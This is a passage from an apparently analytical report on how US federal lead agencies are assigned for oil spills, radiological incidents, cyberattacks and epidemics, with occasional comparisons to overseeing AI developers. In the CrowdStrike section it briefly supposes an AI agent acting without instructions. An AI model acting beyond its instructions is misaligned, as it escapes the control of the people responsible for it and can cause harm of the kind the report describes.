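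The NCP stays in force even when some or all of the ESFs are active. The January 2024 text of that rule still refers to the Federal Response Plan, which the government replaced in 2004.

Leading ESF #10 has never meant leading the whole response. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and contaminated offices on Capitol Hill. Senator Barbara Mikulski asked at a hearing who was in charge of the decontamination. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said that her agency led the hazardous materials function, the White House's Office of Homeland Security coordinated the overall response, and the person in charge at each site ran the work there. On Capitol Hill, that meant the Sergeant at Arms of the House or the Senate. Her answer was consistent with the plans, but it did not identify a single person in charge.

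### Deepwater Horizon

The largest test of the NCP began on 20 April 2010 with an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which then sank in the Gulf of Mexico. More than 200 million gallons of oil, many times the amount lost from the *Exxon Valdez*, escaped before engineers capped the well in July. Because the spill began with an explosion, it might have qualified as a major disaster, but it received no Stafford Act declaration and the response stayed under the NCP.

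On 29 April, nine days after the explosion, the Deepwater Horizon spill became the first incident designated a "spill of national significance". On 1 May, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, named Admiral Thad Allen as National Incident Commander. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Spills of national significance* (2026), leaves that appointment to the Commandant of the Coast Guard, the post Allen held at the time.

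The designation adds a senior official but no money or legal powers. On the coast, the National Incident Commander takes over from the OSC in dealing with the public and coordinating resources at the national level. Inland, the EPA can name a senior official only to assist the OSC with those tasks. In 2010, the layers below Allen included a Unified Area Command that oversaw operations across the Gulf, command posts that worked with local officials, and smaller branches and staging areas that distributed equipment.

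BP, the company responsible for the well, did much of the work under federal direction. The Coast Guard had the legal power to take over, but it had no equipment of its own for closing a well about 5,000 feet under water. Without BP, the response would have lost the people who knew how to stop the leak. An agency with similar powers over an AI developer might depend just as much on the developer's engineers.

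BP's money made the response easier. BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars, in connection with the disaster. Because they paid response costs and compensation directly, the spill didn't test the fund's limit for a single incident. The success of that part of the response is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a much smaller company caused a spill on the same scale.

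Relations with the states were harder because officials on the Gulf coast were used to hurricanes, which states manage with federal support. Under the NCP, federal officials direct the response. Governors who expected to request help and decide how to use it could instead have to ask a Coast Guard officer for permission.

FEMA did not coordinate the response, but it lent staff who were used to working with local communities. It sent a team to answer questions from community groups and businesses, ran the community relations section in New Orleans, and provided press officers and foreign-language help. The Coast Guard evidently needed some of FEMA's skills, even though it did not need FEMA's legal authority.

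Allen thought the problem was more than public relations. He called trying to reconcile the NRF and the NCP during a major disaster "not a good business practice", and wanted the conflict settled beforehand in law, policy and doctrine. The 2016 oil and chemical annex may help with doctrine, but the OSC still has the power to direct a spill response. A governor who disagreed with the OSC in the next large spill would be in much the same legal position as governors were in 2010.

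## Nuclear and radiological incidents, where the lead follows the owner or licensor of the material

The lead agency for a radiation incident usually depends on who owned or licensed the material, whereas for an oil spill, the choice between the EPA and the Coast Guard depends on where the spill happens. The Department of Defense leads if the radioactive material came from one of its facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, leads if it came from a commercial reactor. If no federal agency owned or licensed the material, the lead depends on location, as it does for an oil spill.

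Under the US government's interagency annex of May 2023, the lead agency is the one that owns, authorises, regulates or is otherwise responsible for the facility or activity behind the incident, and that has authority to manage federal actions at the site. The *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the NRP* (2004), part of the National Response Plan, already gave the lead to the agency responsible for the facility or activity.

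This makes practical sense. The NRC has inspectors assigned to each nuclear power plant and legal authority over the company that runs it, while another agency would have to spend the first hours learning how the plant works. (The rule would be harder to apply to AI developers, which no federal agency licenses in this way.)

| What is involved | Lead federal agency |
|---|---|
| Reactor or other facility licensed by the NRC, or by a state under an agreement with the NRC | NRC; FEMA may coordinate the federal response outside the site |
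| Defense or Energy Department facility | The department that owns or operates it |
| Nuclear weapon, including one in transit | Defense or Energy, whichever has custody |
| Other radioactive material in transit | Defense or Energy for their own shipments; NRC for licensed material; otherwise the Coast Guard in the coastal zone and the EPA elsewhere |
| Spacecraft carrying radioactive material | NASA or Defense for spacecraft they manage; the Coast Guard or EPA for some others |
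| Lost, found or abandoned material, with no deliberate act | Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Unknown or unlicensed material | The Coast Guard in the coastal zone if the material was not imported; otherwise usually the EPA |
| Material imported by accident and stopped at the border | Customs and Border Protection |
| Contaminated imported goods that have already reached consumers | EPA |
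| US help to a foreign government | State Department |
| Any deliberate incident | DHS, through FEMA; the FBI leads the law enforcement response |

Custody can give a department considerable power over an accident site. If a truck carrying a nuclear weapon in the Department of Energy's custody crashes, the department leads the response and can set up a "national security area" around the wreck. The Department of Defense can set up a similar area for weapons in its custody, even on private land. It tries to get the landowner's consent, but military necessity determines the boundary.

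The EPA is the fallback lead for many incidents not assigned to another agency. It also leads when the owner of a licensed facility is bankrupt or otherwise unable to respond. An ownership rule needs this fallback because an owner may fail while the material is still dangerous.

The table of lead agencies seems to leave out commercial spacecraft. The Coast Guard's assignment excludes spacecraft licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the EPA's excludes anything a federal agency licenses. The FAA reviews radioactive payloads case by case and requires launch companies to have accident plans, but the table doesn't name it as a lead agency. The general rule might make the FAA the lead because it is the licensing agency, though it is unclear whether it has the authority to manage a contaminated crash site.

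An incident can also have more than one lead agency, because each agency's responsibilities depend on its legal authority. The agencies are supposed to coordinate through national structures, such as a Unified Coordination Group. If a state asks the wrong agency for help, that agency has to notify the right one.

### Three Mile Island

The present division of work at commercial reactors owes much to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. The federal government already had a plan for radiation accidents, which thirteen agencies had joined voluntarily in 1961, according to the Southern States Energy Board (2026), a regional body of state governments. But the plan did not prevent confusion over who should advise the governor and what to advise.

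Two days into the accident, NRC officials near Washington misunderstood a radiation measurement taken directly above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Pennsylvania's radiation experts disagreed. Governor Dick Thornburgh first advised people within ten miles to stay indoors, then later that day advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left, including many his advice did not cover.

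President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the plant, which gave the governor and the press one authoritative federal source on the reactor. A presidential commission under John Kemeny later found that the emergency response was extremely confused and communication was poor at every level. FEMA began work only on 1 April, four days after the accident started, so it could not have done much about this.

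In December 1979, President Carter gave FEMA the lead for emergency planning outside nuclear plants. The following year, Congress ordered a national plan for reactor accidents, and FEMA published one that December. The Federal Radiological Emergency Response Plan of 1985 extended federal planning to other peacetime radiation emergencies.

The split between the plant and its surroundings has lasted. Under an agreement reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, FEMA assesses the emergency plans for the surrounding area and reports its findings to the NRC. The NRC considers these alongside its own findings about the plant and judges whether preparations as a whole are good enough. It can use that judgement in deciding whether to issue a licence or let a plant keep operating.

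This gives FEMA's findings some force, even though FEMA doesn't license reactors. FEMA also helps the NRC review applications for new sites by assessing whether obstacles to emergency planning could be removed. FEMA's programme for communities around nuclear plants is now in its fifth decade, according to its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023).

### The four emergency classes

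A reactor operator can judge whether a problem is an emergency by using the NRC's four emergency classes, which range from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". The interagency annex defines the classes by the condition of the plant and the expected radioactive release.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, or there is a security threat | None that requires action or monitoring outside the site |
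| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or may do so, or a hostile act threatens staff or equipment | At most a small fraction of the EPA's guideline doses |
| Site area emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public, or serious hostile action | No doses above the EPA's guidelines beyond the site boundary |
| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or melting, or soon will be, and containment could fail; or attackers have taken physical control | Doses above the EPA's guidelines beyond the immediate area of the site |

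The EPA's guidelines, known as Protective Action Guides, are radiation doses at which officials should consider measures such as evacuation or sheltering.

Each plant has its own list of thresholds, called emergency action levels, that determine which class the operator declares. They include instrument readings and specific events. Under a typical plan, the operator declares a site area emergency if the plant's safety equipment loses all alternating-current power for 15 minutes. The operator and the authorities agree on these thresholds before an accident, so staff don't have to debate what counts as "major" during one.

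Under the NRC's long-standing rule for power reactors, the operator is supposed to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that the plant has crossed a threshold. It must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration, and must then notify the NRC no later than an hour after the declaration. The operator notifies state and local authorities first because they decide whether people should evacuate.

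A plant must notify officials even at the lowest emergency class, when it may not have released any radiation. Officials therefore receive some calls about events that turn out to be minor, but they also have more time to prepare if conditions at the plant get worse.

The NRC leads at a licensed reactor from the start, whatever the class of emergency. In older plans, the class helped determine whether DHS became involved. Under the National Response Team's *Annex DD Nuclear Radiological Incident*, reactor emergencies below a general emergency generally didn't need overall coordination by DHS. The 2023 annex relies instead on the On-Scene Coordinator's judgement of the damage and of what the state and the operator can handle.

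Thresholds work well for reactors because engineers know in advance which instruments to watch, but no control room monitors a radioactive capsule lost from a hospital. The NRC also has a simpler system of only two emergency classes for nuclear materials and fuel facilities.

### A reactor accident

If a commercial reactor loses cooling and its fuel starts to overheat, the operator declares an alert and calls the state, the surrounding counties and the NRC's 24-hour operations centre. NRC specialists independently calculate the damage and how the reactor's condition might change. Another NRC team estimates the public's exposure and checks the operator's advice.

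The company still runs the reactor. The NRC can monitor, advise and direct the company, and in extraordinary situations can order specific actions at certain facilities. The Coast Guard oversees an oil company in a similar way, except that the annex does not describe the NRC bringing in its own crew to operate the plant.

If the accident becomes a general emergency, the operator recommends protective measures and state or local officials decide whether to follow them. Officials would generally evacuate at least everyone within two miles of the plant and people up to five miles downwind. They would probably advise others within ten miles to go indoors. A larger zone, reaching about 50 miles from the plant, is used mainly to plan for contaminated food and water.

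Once an accident affects the area around the site, FEMA may coordinate the federal response there while the NRC remains the main federal authority on the site. If the president makes a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA leads the overall federal response and an NRC representative joins the Unified Coordination Group. Without a declaration, the annex sets no fixed point at which FEMA must take over coordination outside the site.

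The FBI becomes involved if someone may have caused the accident deliberately, and every commercial nuclear power plant already has an FBI liaison agent. The annex assigns all deliberate incidents to FEMA, but keeps the NRC in charge of the federal response on a reactor site. If someone sabotaged a reactor, the NRC could therefore oversee the plant while FEMA coordinated help for the public and the FBI ran the investigation.

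### A source in a scrapyard

Most radiation incidents are much smaller and involve the loss, theft or poor handling of fairly weak sources. A typical one might begin when a load of scrap metal sets off a radiation detector at a scrapyard gate. The driver doesn't know what is in the load, and nobody can find a serial number.

The table lists the Department of Energy as the lead agency for accidental incidents involving lost, found or abandoned material. The EPA leads for incidents involving unknown or unlicensed material, unless the Coast Guard or Customs and Border Protection has that role. Even a simple case, such as an unidentified capsule in a scrapyard, fits both descriptions, and the annex is unclear about which should take priority.

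This may matter less than it seems. Local responders can reduce exposure by keeping people away from the load, whoever owns the source. A state can ask the Department of Energy to send a radiological assistance team to identify the source. Under the annex, one of the competent agencies in the table should also assess an incident until officials choose a lead.

The team's findings could change the lead again. The team might trace the capsule by its serial number to a hospital with an NRC licence, which would bring in the NRC. If the capsule came from an Energy laboratory, Energy would be responsible both as the owner and as the agency that deals with abandoned sources. If someone had stolen it to hurt people, the FBI would take over the law enforcement response and FEMA would lead the rest of the federal effort.

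The ownership rule therefore works worst at the start of an incident with an unknown source, when responders most need to know whom to call. It works much better for a reactor, because its owner is already known.

### A radiological bomb

A radiological bomb, or "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It is not a nuclear weapon. According to the interagency annex, most such devices wouldn't release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosives would do more direct harm than the radiation. The contamination could still close part of a city for years.

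The FBI's role can begin before an explosion. If police hear that someone has stolen a radiation source and is building a bomb, they must tell the FBI immediately. The FBI and other agencies then assess whether the threat is credible, how much damage the bomb could do, and what help the local field office needs.

When a threat is credible, the FBI activates its Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group at headquarters. FEMA runs a unit within the group that plans for the effects on the public and can recommend sheltering or evacuation. The FBI's bomb technicians handle the device, with scientific help from the Department of Energy.

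If a bomb made with stolen radioactive material goes off, the lead no longer depends on who owned the material. FEMA leads the response because the act was deliberate, even if the material was stolen from a hospital that held it under an NRC licence. The EPA supports the environmental work through ESF #10. The FBI opens a Joint Operations Center near the scene to manage the investigation and try to prevent further attacks.

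Federal policy is to treat any possible terrorist incident as actual terrorism until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. The FBI can therefore take charge of law enforcement without first proving terrorism. If the explosion turns out to have been an accident, the lead for the response would presumably return to the agency responsible for the material.

Rescue and investigation may conflict at the site of a possible terrorist incident. Saving lives takes priority, but the site is also a federal crime scene, and some of the people leaving it may be witnesses. Agencies must coordinate public statements about the incident with the Attorney General before releasing them, which protects the investigation but could delay information that people nearby need quickly.

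### Who measures the radiation

All of these lead agencies need to know how much radiation there is and where it is going. If each relied on its own measurements, a governor could receive conflicting maps and be little better off than Thornburgh was in 1979. The main safeguard against this is the Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center (FRMAC), a temporary interagency operation at or near the scene. It coordinates federal monitoring on the ground and from aircraft, analyses samples and produces shared assessments for officials.

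A state, the lead agency, FEMA or an On-Scene Coordinator can request the center. It also becomes active when the president makes a Stafford Act declaration for a radiation incident. Most incidents don't need the center, but when it operates, the Department of Energy runs it at first, whichever agency leads the response.

The lead agency can therefore change while the same people keep taking measurements. Energy's specialists could start work on an apparent accident and continue after evidence of an attack led FEMA to take over.

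Several related groups turn measurements into advice:

- The Interagency Modeling and Atmospheric Assessment Center produces a single federal forecast of where airborne material will travel. Its initial response takes about an hour.
- An advisory team from the EPA, the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends protective measures, including restrictions on food and water. It doesn't make the decisions.
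- An interagency task force gives specialist advice inside FEMA's national coordination centre, according to FEMA's *Nuclear Radiological Incident Task Force (NRITF)*.

Energy also supplies many of the people and much of the equipment through its Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), which covers all of the department's nuclear emergency teams. NEST has aircraft that map contamination on the ground, specialists in radiation injuries and scientists who can help the FBI understand a bomb. Its radiological assistance teams work from nine regional offices, each with at least three teams of eight, or at least 216 people in total.

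NEST also responds to nuclear weapons accidents, counters terrorist devices and traces nuclear material to its origin. A long reactor accident would therefore occupy some of the people the government would need if a terrorist threat arose at the same time.

### The handover from Energy to the EPA

The Department of Energy is supposed to hand leadership of FRMAC to the EPA when the work has shifted mainly from the emergency to cleanup and recovery. The EPA then coordinates long-term monitoring, but the lead agency for the incident doesn't necessarily change. For example, the NRC could still be overseeing a damaged reactor while the EPA ran the monitoring around it.

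Energy and the EPA agree on the conditions for a handover case by case, because they are hard to specify in advance. But Energy has limited time, because it expects NEST to have serious difficulty sustaining full-intensity operations for more than several days to a week without substantial help from similar teams. The difficulty could continue after the handover if the EPA still needed NEST's people and equipment.

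Cleanup may not be able to start within a week of an accident. If a reactor were still releasing radiation, Energy would need relief before the conditions for the handover were met. The annex provides for Energy and FEMA to look for more resources in that case, but it doesn't identify a second organisation of the same size and skill.

Funding could also be a problem, since there is no fund like the one for oil spills. Without a Stafford Act declaration, agencies that provide extra help seek reimbursement from the lead agency. Leading the response can therefore be expensive, which gives an agency a reason to argue that an abandoned source belongs to someone else. After a declaration, the federal government normally pays 75 percent of the cost and the state pays the rest.

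### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined planning around reactors in *Emergency Preparedness* (2013). It found that people outside the 10-mile zone generally received less information than those inside, and might evacuate unnecessarily and slow down people in greater danger. GAO recommended that the NRC learn more about how people outside the zone would behave. The NRC generally disagreed with the finding, saying its research showed that their behaviour would not significantly affect evacuations.

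The planning assumptions in the US government's 2023 interagency annex include people leaving uncontaminated areas unnecessarily and causing congestion that slows federal responders. This suggests that GAO had identified a reasonable thing to study, though it doesn't prove the NRC wrong about evacuation times.

For *Nuclear Terrorism Response Plans* (2013), GAO surveyed emergency managers in 27 major cities and concluded that cities needed clearer federal guidance on the capabilities required early in the response to a radiological or nuclear attack. FEMA did not agree with the recommendation, but GAO maintained that the gaps deserved federal attention.

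Early local capabilities matter because federal help may arrive late. According to the 2023 annex, the federal response to a nuclear detonation is likely to be very limited for the first 24 hours and substantially limited for up to 72 hours. During that time, local officials would have to tell people where to shelter and decide where rescuers could safely go, even if federal agencies agreed that FEMA was in charge.

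## Cyber incidents, where the lead is divided by task

After a serious cyberattack, the federal government has three lead agencies. The FBI pursues the attackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, helps victims protect their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates intelligence. Whoever owns the computers is responsible for getting them working again.

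President Obama set up this arrangement in July 2016 through the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as Presidential Policy Directive 41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (NCIRP, 2016), which implements it, followed in December. CISA was not created until 2018, so both documents name an older DHS centre as the lead for helping victims. According to CISA's *NCIRP Background*, the plan also serves as the cyber annex to the Federal Interagency Operational Plan.

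The directive divides the federal work into threat response, asset response and intelligence support. It assigns threat response to the FBI because a foreign government is often at least possibly involved in a significant incident. An agency that can repair a hospital's network usually can't make arrests, and neither ability helps much in learning what a foreign spy service is planning.

### The first days of an attack

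Suppose intruders encrypt the computers of a company that handles payments for several hundred hospitals. Its managers first have to decide whom to tell. When the White House announced the directive, Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said it would help answer a question she often heard from companies: "who do I call for help?", according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The company still has several choices. It can call CISA, an FBI field office or the agency that oversees its sector, and whichever federal agency hears first must quickly tell the others.

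An organisation hit by a cyber incident may not have to call anyone in the first few days, whereas the owner of a leaking fuel tank must call the National Response Center immediately. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the rule that puts it into effect isn't finished. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for organisations outside the federal government, although other laws or contracts may require some of them to report.

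If the company does call, FBI agents may visit to collect evidence, look for links to other attacks and try to identify the intruders. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of the plan, adds that the FBI may have a tool that decrypts the files and can sometimes freeze stolen or extorted money.

If the company asks, CISA's specialists help it fix the weakness the intruders used. CISA also looks for other organisations with the same weakness and publishes advice on fixing it. This may be the most useful part of the federal response for the hospitals, since the attackers could target them next.

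ODNI gathers what the intelligence agencies know about the attackers, identifies gaps in that knowledge and coordinates any new collection. It can also seek to have secret reports declassified or downgraded so that company staff are allowed to read the warnings in them.

The company meanwhile restores its systems, informs its customers and deals with its lawyers. The government typically stays out of this work. HHS, the agency responsible for the health sector, would try to understand how the failure affects hospitals, but it wouldn't run the company's recovery.

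None of the lead agencies has anything like the power of an On-Scene Coordinator at an oil spill. CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can only advise the payments company. The FBI can search or seize computers if it has legal authority, usually a warrant, but that power is for investigating and disrupting crimes, not managing a recovery.

The jobs can also conflict. Investigators may want to copy the encrypted servers before anyone touches them, while the company wants to wipe them and reopen. Under the directive, federal responders are to balance the investigation, public safety and a quick return to normal, which it does not rank. For federal systems, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) leaves the decision to restart with the agency that owns the system. The owner still decides if the attack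 affects several agencies or public services, but it first receives a written recommendation from the White House budget office and the lead agencies for threat and asset response.

Under the 2024 draft, military and intelligence networks each have a single lead for both threat and asset response. US Cyber Command leads for the Defense Department's network, and an intelligence security centre leads for the intelligence agencies' networks.

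### Severity levels and "significant" incidents

Federal agencies rate cyber incidents on a six-level scale. The colours in the table come from Matthews's summary in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a late November 2026 Newsweek article that the magazine's staff produced with an AI assistant.

| Level | Name and colour | Expected effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
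| 0 | Baseline, white | An unconfirmed or insignificant event |
| 1 | Low, green | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | May affect them |
| 3 | High, orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Severe, red | Likely to have a significant effect on safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
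| 5 | Emergency, black | An imminent threat to widespread infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

An incident becomes "significant" at level 3. The directive defines a significant incident as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A group of related incidents can qualify together even if each one is minor. A "major incident" on a federal network, a category from a separate information security law, is automatically significant.

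These definitions leave much more to judgement than the emergency thresholds at a nuclear plant. No instrument measures harm to public confidence, and officials may not know how many organisations the attackers have breached in the first days of an intrusion. CISA acknowledges in the draft that the scale is qualitative and not meant for calculating risk.

The numbers could also confuse emergency managers because FEMA's scale for activating its national coordination centre runs in the opposite direction. A level 5 cyber emergency corresponds to FEMA's level 1. DHS included a conversion table in the 2016 plan.

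### How a Cyber UCG forms and dissolves

A significant incident may lead to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), which can form in three ways:

- The National Security Council's committees of senior officials, or the Cyber Response Group, a White House body that coordinates cyber policy, can order it.
- Two or more agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group can ask for it.
- It must form if a significant incident hits infrastructure on a list kept by the Secretary of Homeland Security, where an attack could reasonably cause a regional or national catastrophe.

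Only the third route is automatic, which keeps officials from debating whether to meet while, say, a large part of the power grid is under attack.

The FBI, CISA and ODNI normally sit on the Cyber UCG, along with the agencies responsible for the affected sectors. State governments and companies can join when they have something important to contribute, though companies do so voluntarily. As in other UCGs, no member can overrule the rest, so the Cyber Response Group tries to settle disputes and can refer them to a higher level. If a cyberattack blacked out a city, the Cyber UCG would form a combined group with the agency or UCG handling the physical effects.

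The group dissolves when the response no longer needs the resources or authority of more than one agency, or when the agencies no longer need their special procedures for coordinating it. The head of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days. The directive does not require anyone to publish that report.

### A second declaration, with a small fund

To release money for a cyber incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security must make a declaration under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which Congress passed in November 2021. This is separate from calling the incident significant under the directive, which is not enough to release money. According to CISA, the Secretary has to consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official, and find that the incident is significant and that existing resources are unlikely to be sufficient.

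A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. During that time, CISA coordinates the asset response of every federal agency and can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The statute, GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, allows the fund to support federal, state, local and tribal governments as well as public and private bodies. The payments company could therefore receive help that the Stafford Act probably would not have provided.

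Congress authorised $20 million a year for the fund. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* indicates that the first year's money, $19.95 million after a small transfer to the department's inspector general, carried over unspent into the second year. OpenOMB also lists what appears to be the 2026 instalment, which was the same size. If the fund received that amount each year from 2022 to 2026 and none of it was spent, it would hold just under $100 million, about 1 percent of the balance of the oil spill fund.

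No declaration under the Act appears to be public, so the fund may never have paid for a response. That could mean that agencies had enough money to respond to every attack since 2021, or that the test is too strict to be useful. According to GovInfo, the money expires on 30 September 2028, and the powers of the Secretary and CISA lapse that November, seven years after the Act.

### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

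The two best-known Cyber UCGs worked at almost the same time. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received a compromised update. FireEye, a private security company, found the intrusion and made it public on 13 December. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products the same day.

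By 16 December, the FBI, CISA and ODNI had formed a Cyber UCG, with support from the National Security Agency. The White House later said that the Russians had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The victims included DHS and the Justice Department, which between them were responsible for two of the three lines of the response. A plan that relies on a few expert agencies is vulnerable if the attackers are reading those agencies' email.

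The second group dealt with flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, which Microsoft disclosed on 2 March 2021. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had already been using the flaws, and other hackers soon did too. The flaws exposed tens of thousands of organisations, many too small to have security staff. The same four agencies took part, but this time the White House also brought private companies into the group. Microsoft released a tool that let small organisations protect their servers with one click, and the White House gave this cooperation part of the credit for the tool.

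Some owners still didn't act. In April, the FBI obtained a search warrant that let it delete malicious scripts from hundreds of servers in the United States without asking the owners first. This was the most forceful step of either response. It also blurred the division of labour, since removing malicious code from a victim's server looks much more like CISA's job than the FBI's.

The White House stood down both groups on 19 April 2021 and returned the remaining work to normal procedures. GAO reviewed the two responses in January 2022. Agencies told GAO that working with companies had made them more efficient and that the groups had given everyone a single place to talk. But they also said that sharing information with one another was slow and difficult, and they had trouble collecting evidence because some agencies had kept much less data than others. Because these were largely the agencies'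 own assessments, the problems they reported are more credible than the successes.

SolarWinds never received a fuller independent review. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board and directed it to first review the events that led to the SolarWinds group. The board instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. In January 2025, DHS dismissed the board's members.

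### CrowdStrike, a failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but the computers that had crashed couldn't restart normally, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

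This could have counted as a cyber incident. The directive's definition covers events on a network that jeopardise the "availability" of computers, and it doesn't require an attacker. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks. The effects on air travel and medical care could also have justified a rating of level 3 or higher. It is less clear whether the definition covers an AI agent acting without instructions.

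The division of labour was much less useful. In the first hours, the FBI and the intelligence agencies could help establish that nobody had attacked CrowdStrike. After that, there was no intruder for the FBI to pursue or foreign involvement for ODNI to investigate. CISA could pass on repair instructions and warn that criminals were sending fake ones, but the fix had to come from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. No Cyber UCG is publicly known to have formed.

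Even the severity scale partly assumes an intruder. Besides the expected harm, it has a column for "observed actions", which runs from engagement with a target through presence in its systems to an actual effect. Officials can raise the rating as a hacker moves through these stages, before the worst happens, but CrowdStrike's update reached the last stage within minutes.

The plan also gives little guidance on the decisions that mattered most. No federal lead was responsible for deciding whether a supplier should send an update to all its customers at once, or which hospitals should get scarce technicians first. The conventional emergency system could have helped allocate technicians, but its officials would have needed to know quickly which hospitals were in trouble.

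Failures of this kind are unlikely to become rarer. Matthews reports a series of disruptions in November 2026 that included a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and trouble at banks. US officials said they had no evidence that the series as a whole was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, blamed outages partly on companies rushing out updates with too little testing. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said companies must choose between installing fixes quickly, which risks breaking essential systems, and waiting, which leaves those systems open to attackers armed with AI. The cyber plan is mainly designed to help with such attacks.

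### The draft revision

The December 2024 draft would keep the three lead agencies and change mostly how they work together.

The revised plan would apply from level 2, before an incident counts as significant, so agencies could start coordinating while they were still working out how bad it was. The draft divides the work into detection and response, with tables of the main decisions in each phase and who makes them. For example, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group would decide an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed, whereas under the 2016 plan the FBI's, CISA's and ODNI's cyber centres assess severity together. The new process brings in more expertise but could take longer.

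The draft also adds the 2021 declaration and fund, and gives a larger role to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. CISA promises regular updates and further plans for particular contingencies. The draft states more firmly that the plan covers only the cyber part of an incident. If a hacked water plant poisoned people, for example, agencies would manage the medical emergency under other arrangements. The plan would remain voluntary for private companies, and the draft would give CISA no power over them.

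CISA (2023) had scheduled the revision for the end of 2024, but public comments didn't close until 14 February 2025. CISA's status page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still listed it as a draft in August 2025, and Matthews still described it as one in late November 2026. CISA doesn't appear to have announced a final version, so the 2016 plan presumably remains in force. That plan was also slow to be finished. According to E&E News' *White House moves to finish national cyberattack recovery plan*, it had been in draft since 2010 when Obama ordered its completion in 2016.

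### Cuts at the lead agencies

The plan depends on three agencies that have changed considerably since CISA wrote the draft. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and in October 2026 *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described it as "still recovering from major workforce cuts". Nick Andersen has run the agency as acting director since February, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. CISA's new strategy calls for a review of its core services to begin within 60 days, with an implementation plan due within 180 days.

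In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. The reorganisation reportedly extended to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, through which ODNI leads intelligence support under the directive. The FBI moved many agents to immigration enforcement in 2025, though it is unclear how much this reduced its cyber work.

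None of these changes altered the directive's assignments. But CISA does its part in the response largely by sending experts to organisations that ask for them, so with fewer experts it can help fewer victims at once. The Exchange attack, which happened when CISA still had its full staff, exposed tens of thousands of organisations within weeks.

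## Disease outbreaks, and how the lead changed hands during COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, federal plans named HHS as the lead agency for an epidemic. President Trump confirmed that role on 13 March. Five days later, he told FEMA to lead the response instead.

### What HHS leads and what FEMA does

The 2008 *Biological Incident Annex* made HHS the primary federal agency for the public health and medical response to a natural outbreak or a biological attack, and the 2017 and 2023 editions kept it as the lead.

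The Public Health Service Act also directs HHS to lead federal public health and medical responses. It lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency, which allows HHS to suspend or modify certain legal requirements. The secretary can act to stop a disease from entering the country or spreading between states, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, exercises this power day to day. Within each state, state and local health departments hold most of the authority and can take different measures from those the federal government proposes.

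The statute covers health and medicine, but a severe epidemic can also close schools, disrupt supply chains and leave people without food or shelter. Under FEMA's 2023 annex, which agency coordinates the response to these wider effects depends largely on whether the president has made a Stafford Act declaration. HHS coordinates the other agencies if there is no declaration, and can ask FEMA to help manage the incident. Once the president makes one, FEMA takes over the coordination and can use disaster funds, while HHS continues to lead on public health.

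HHS has no comparable source of money. Congress created a Public Health Emergency Fund, but it is empty, so HHS may have to ask for an appropriation in the middle of an outbreak. If HHS asks another agency for help under the Economy Act, it has to repay that agency's costs.

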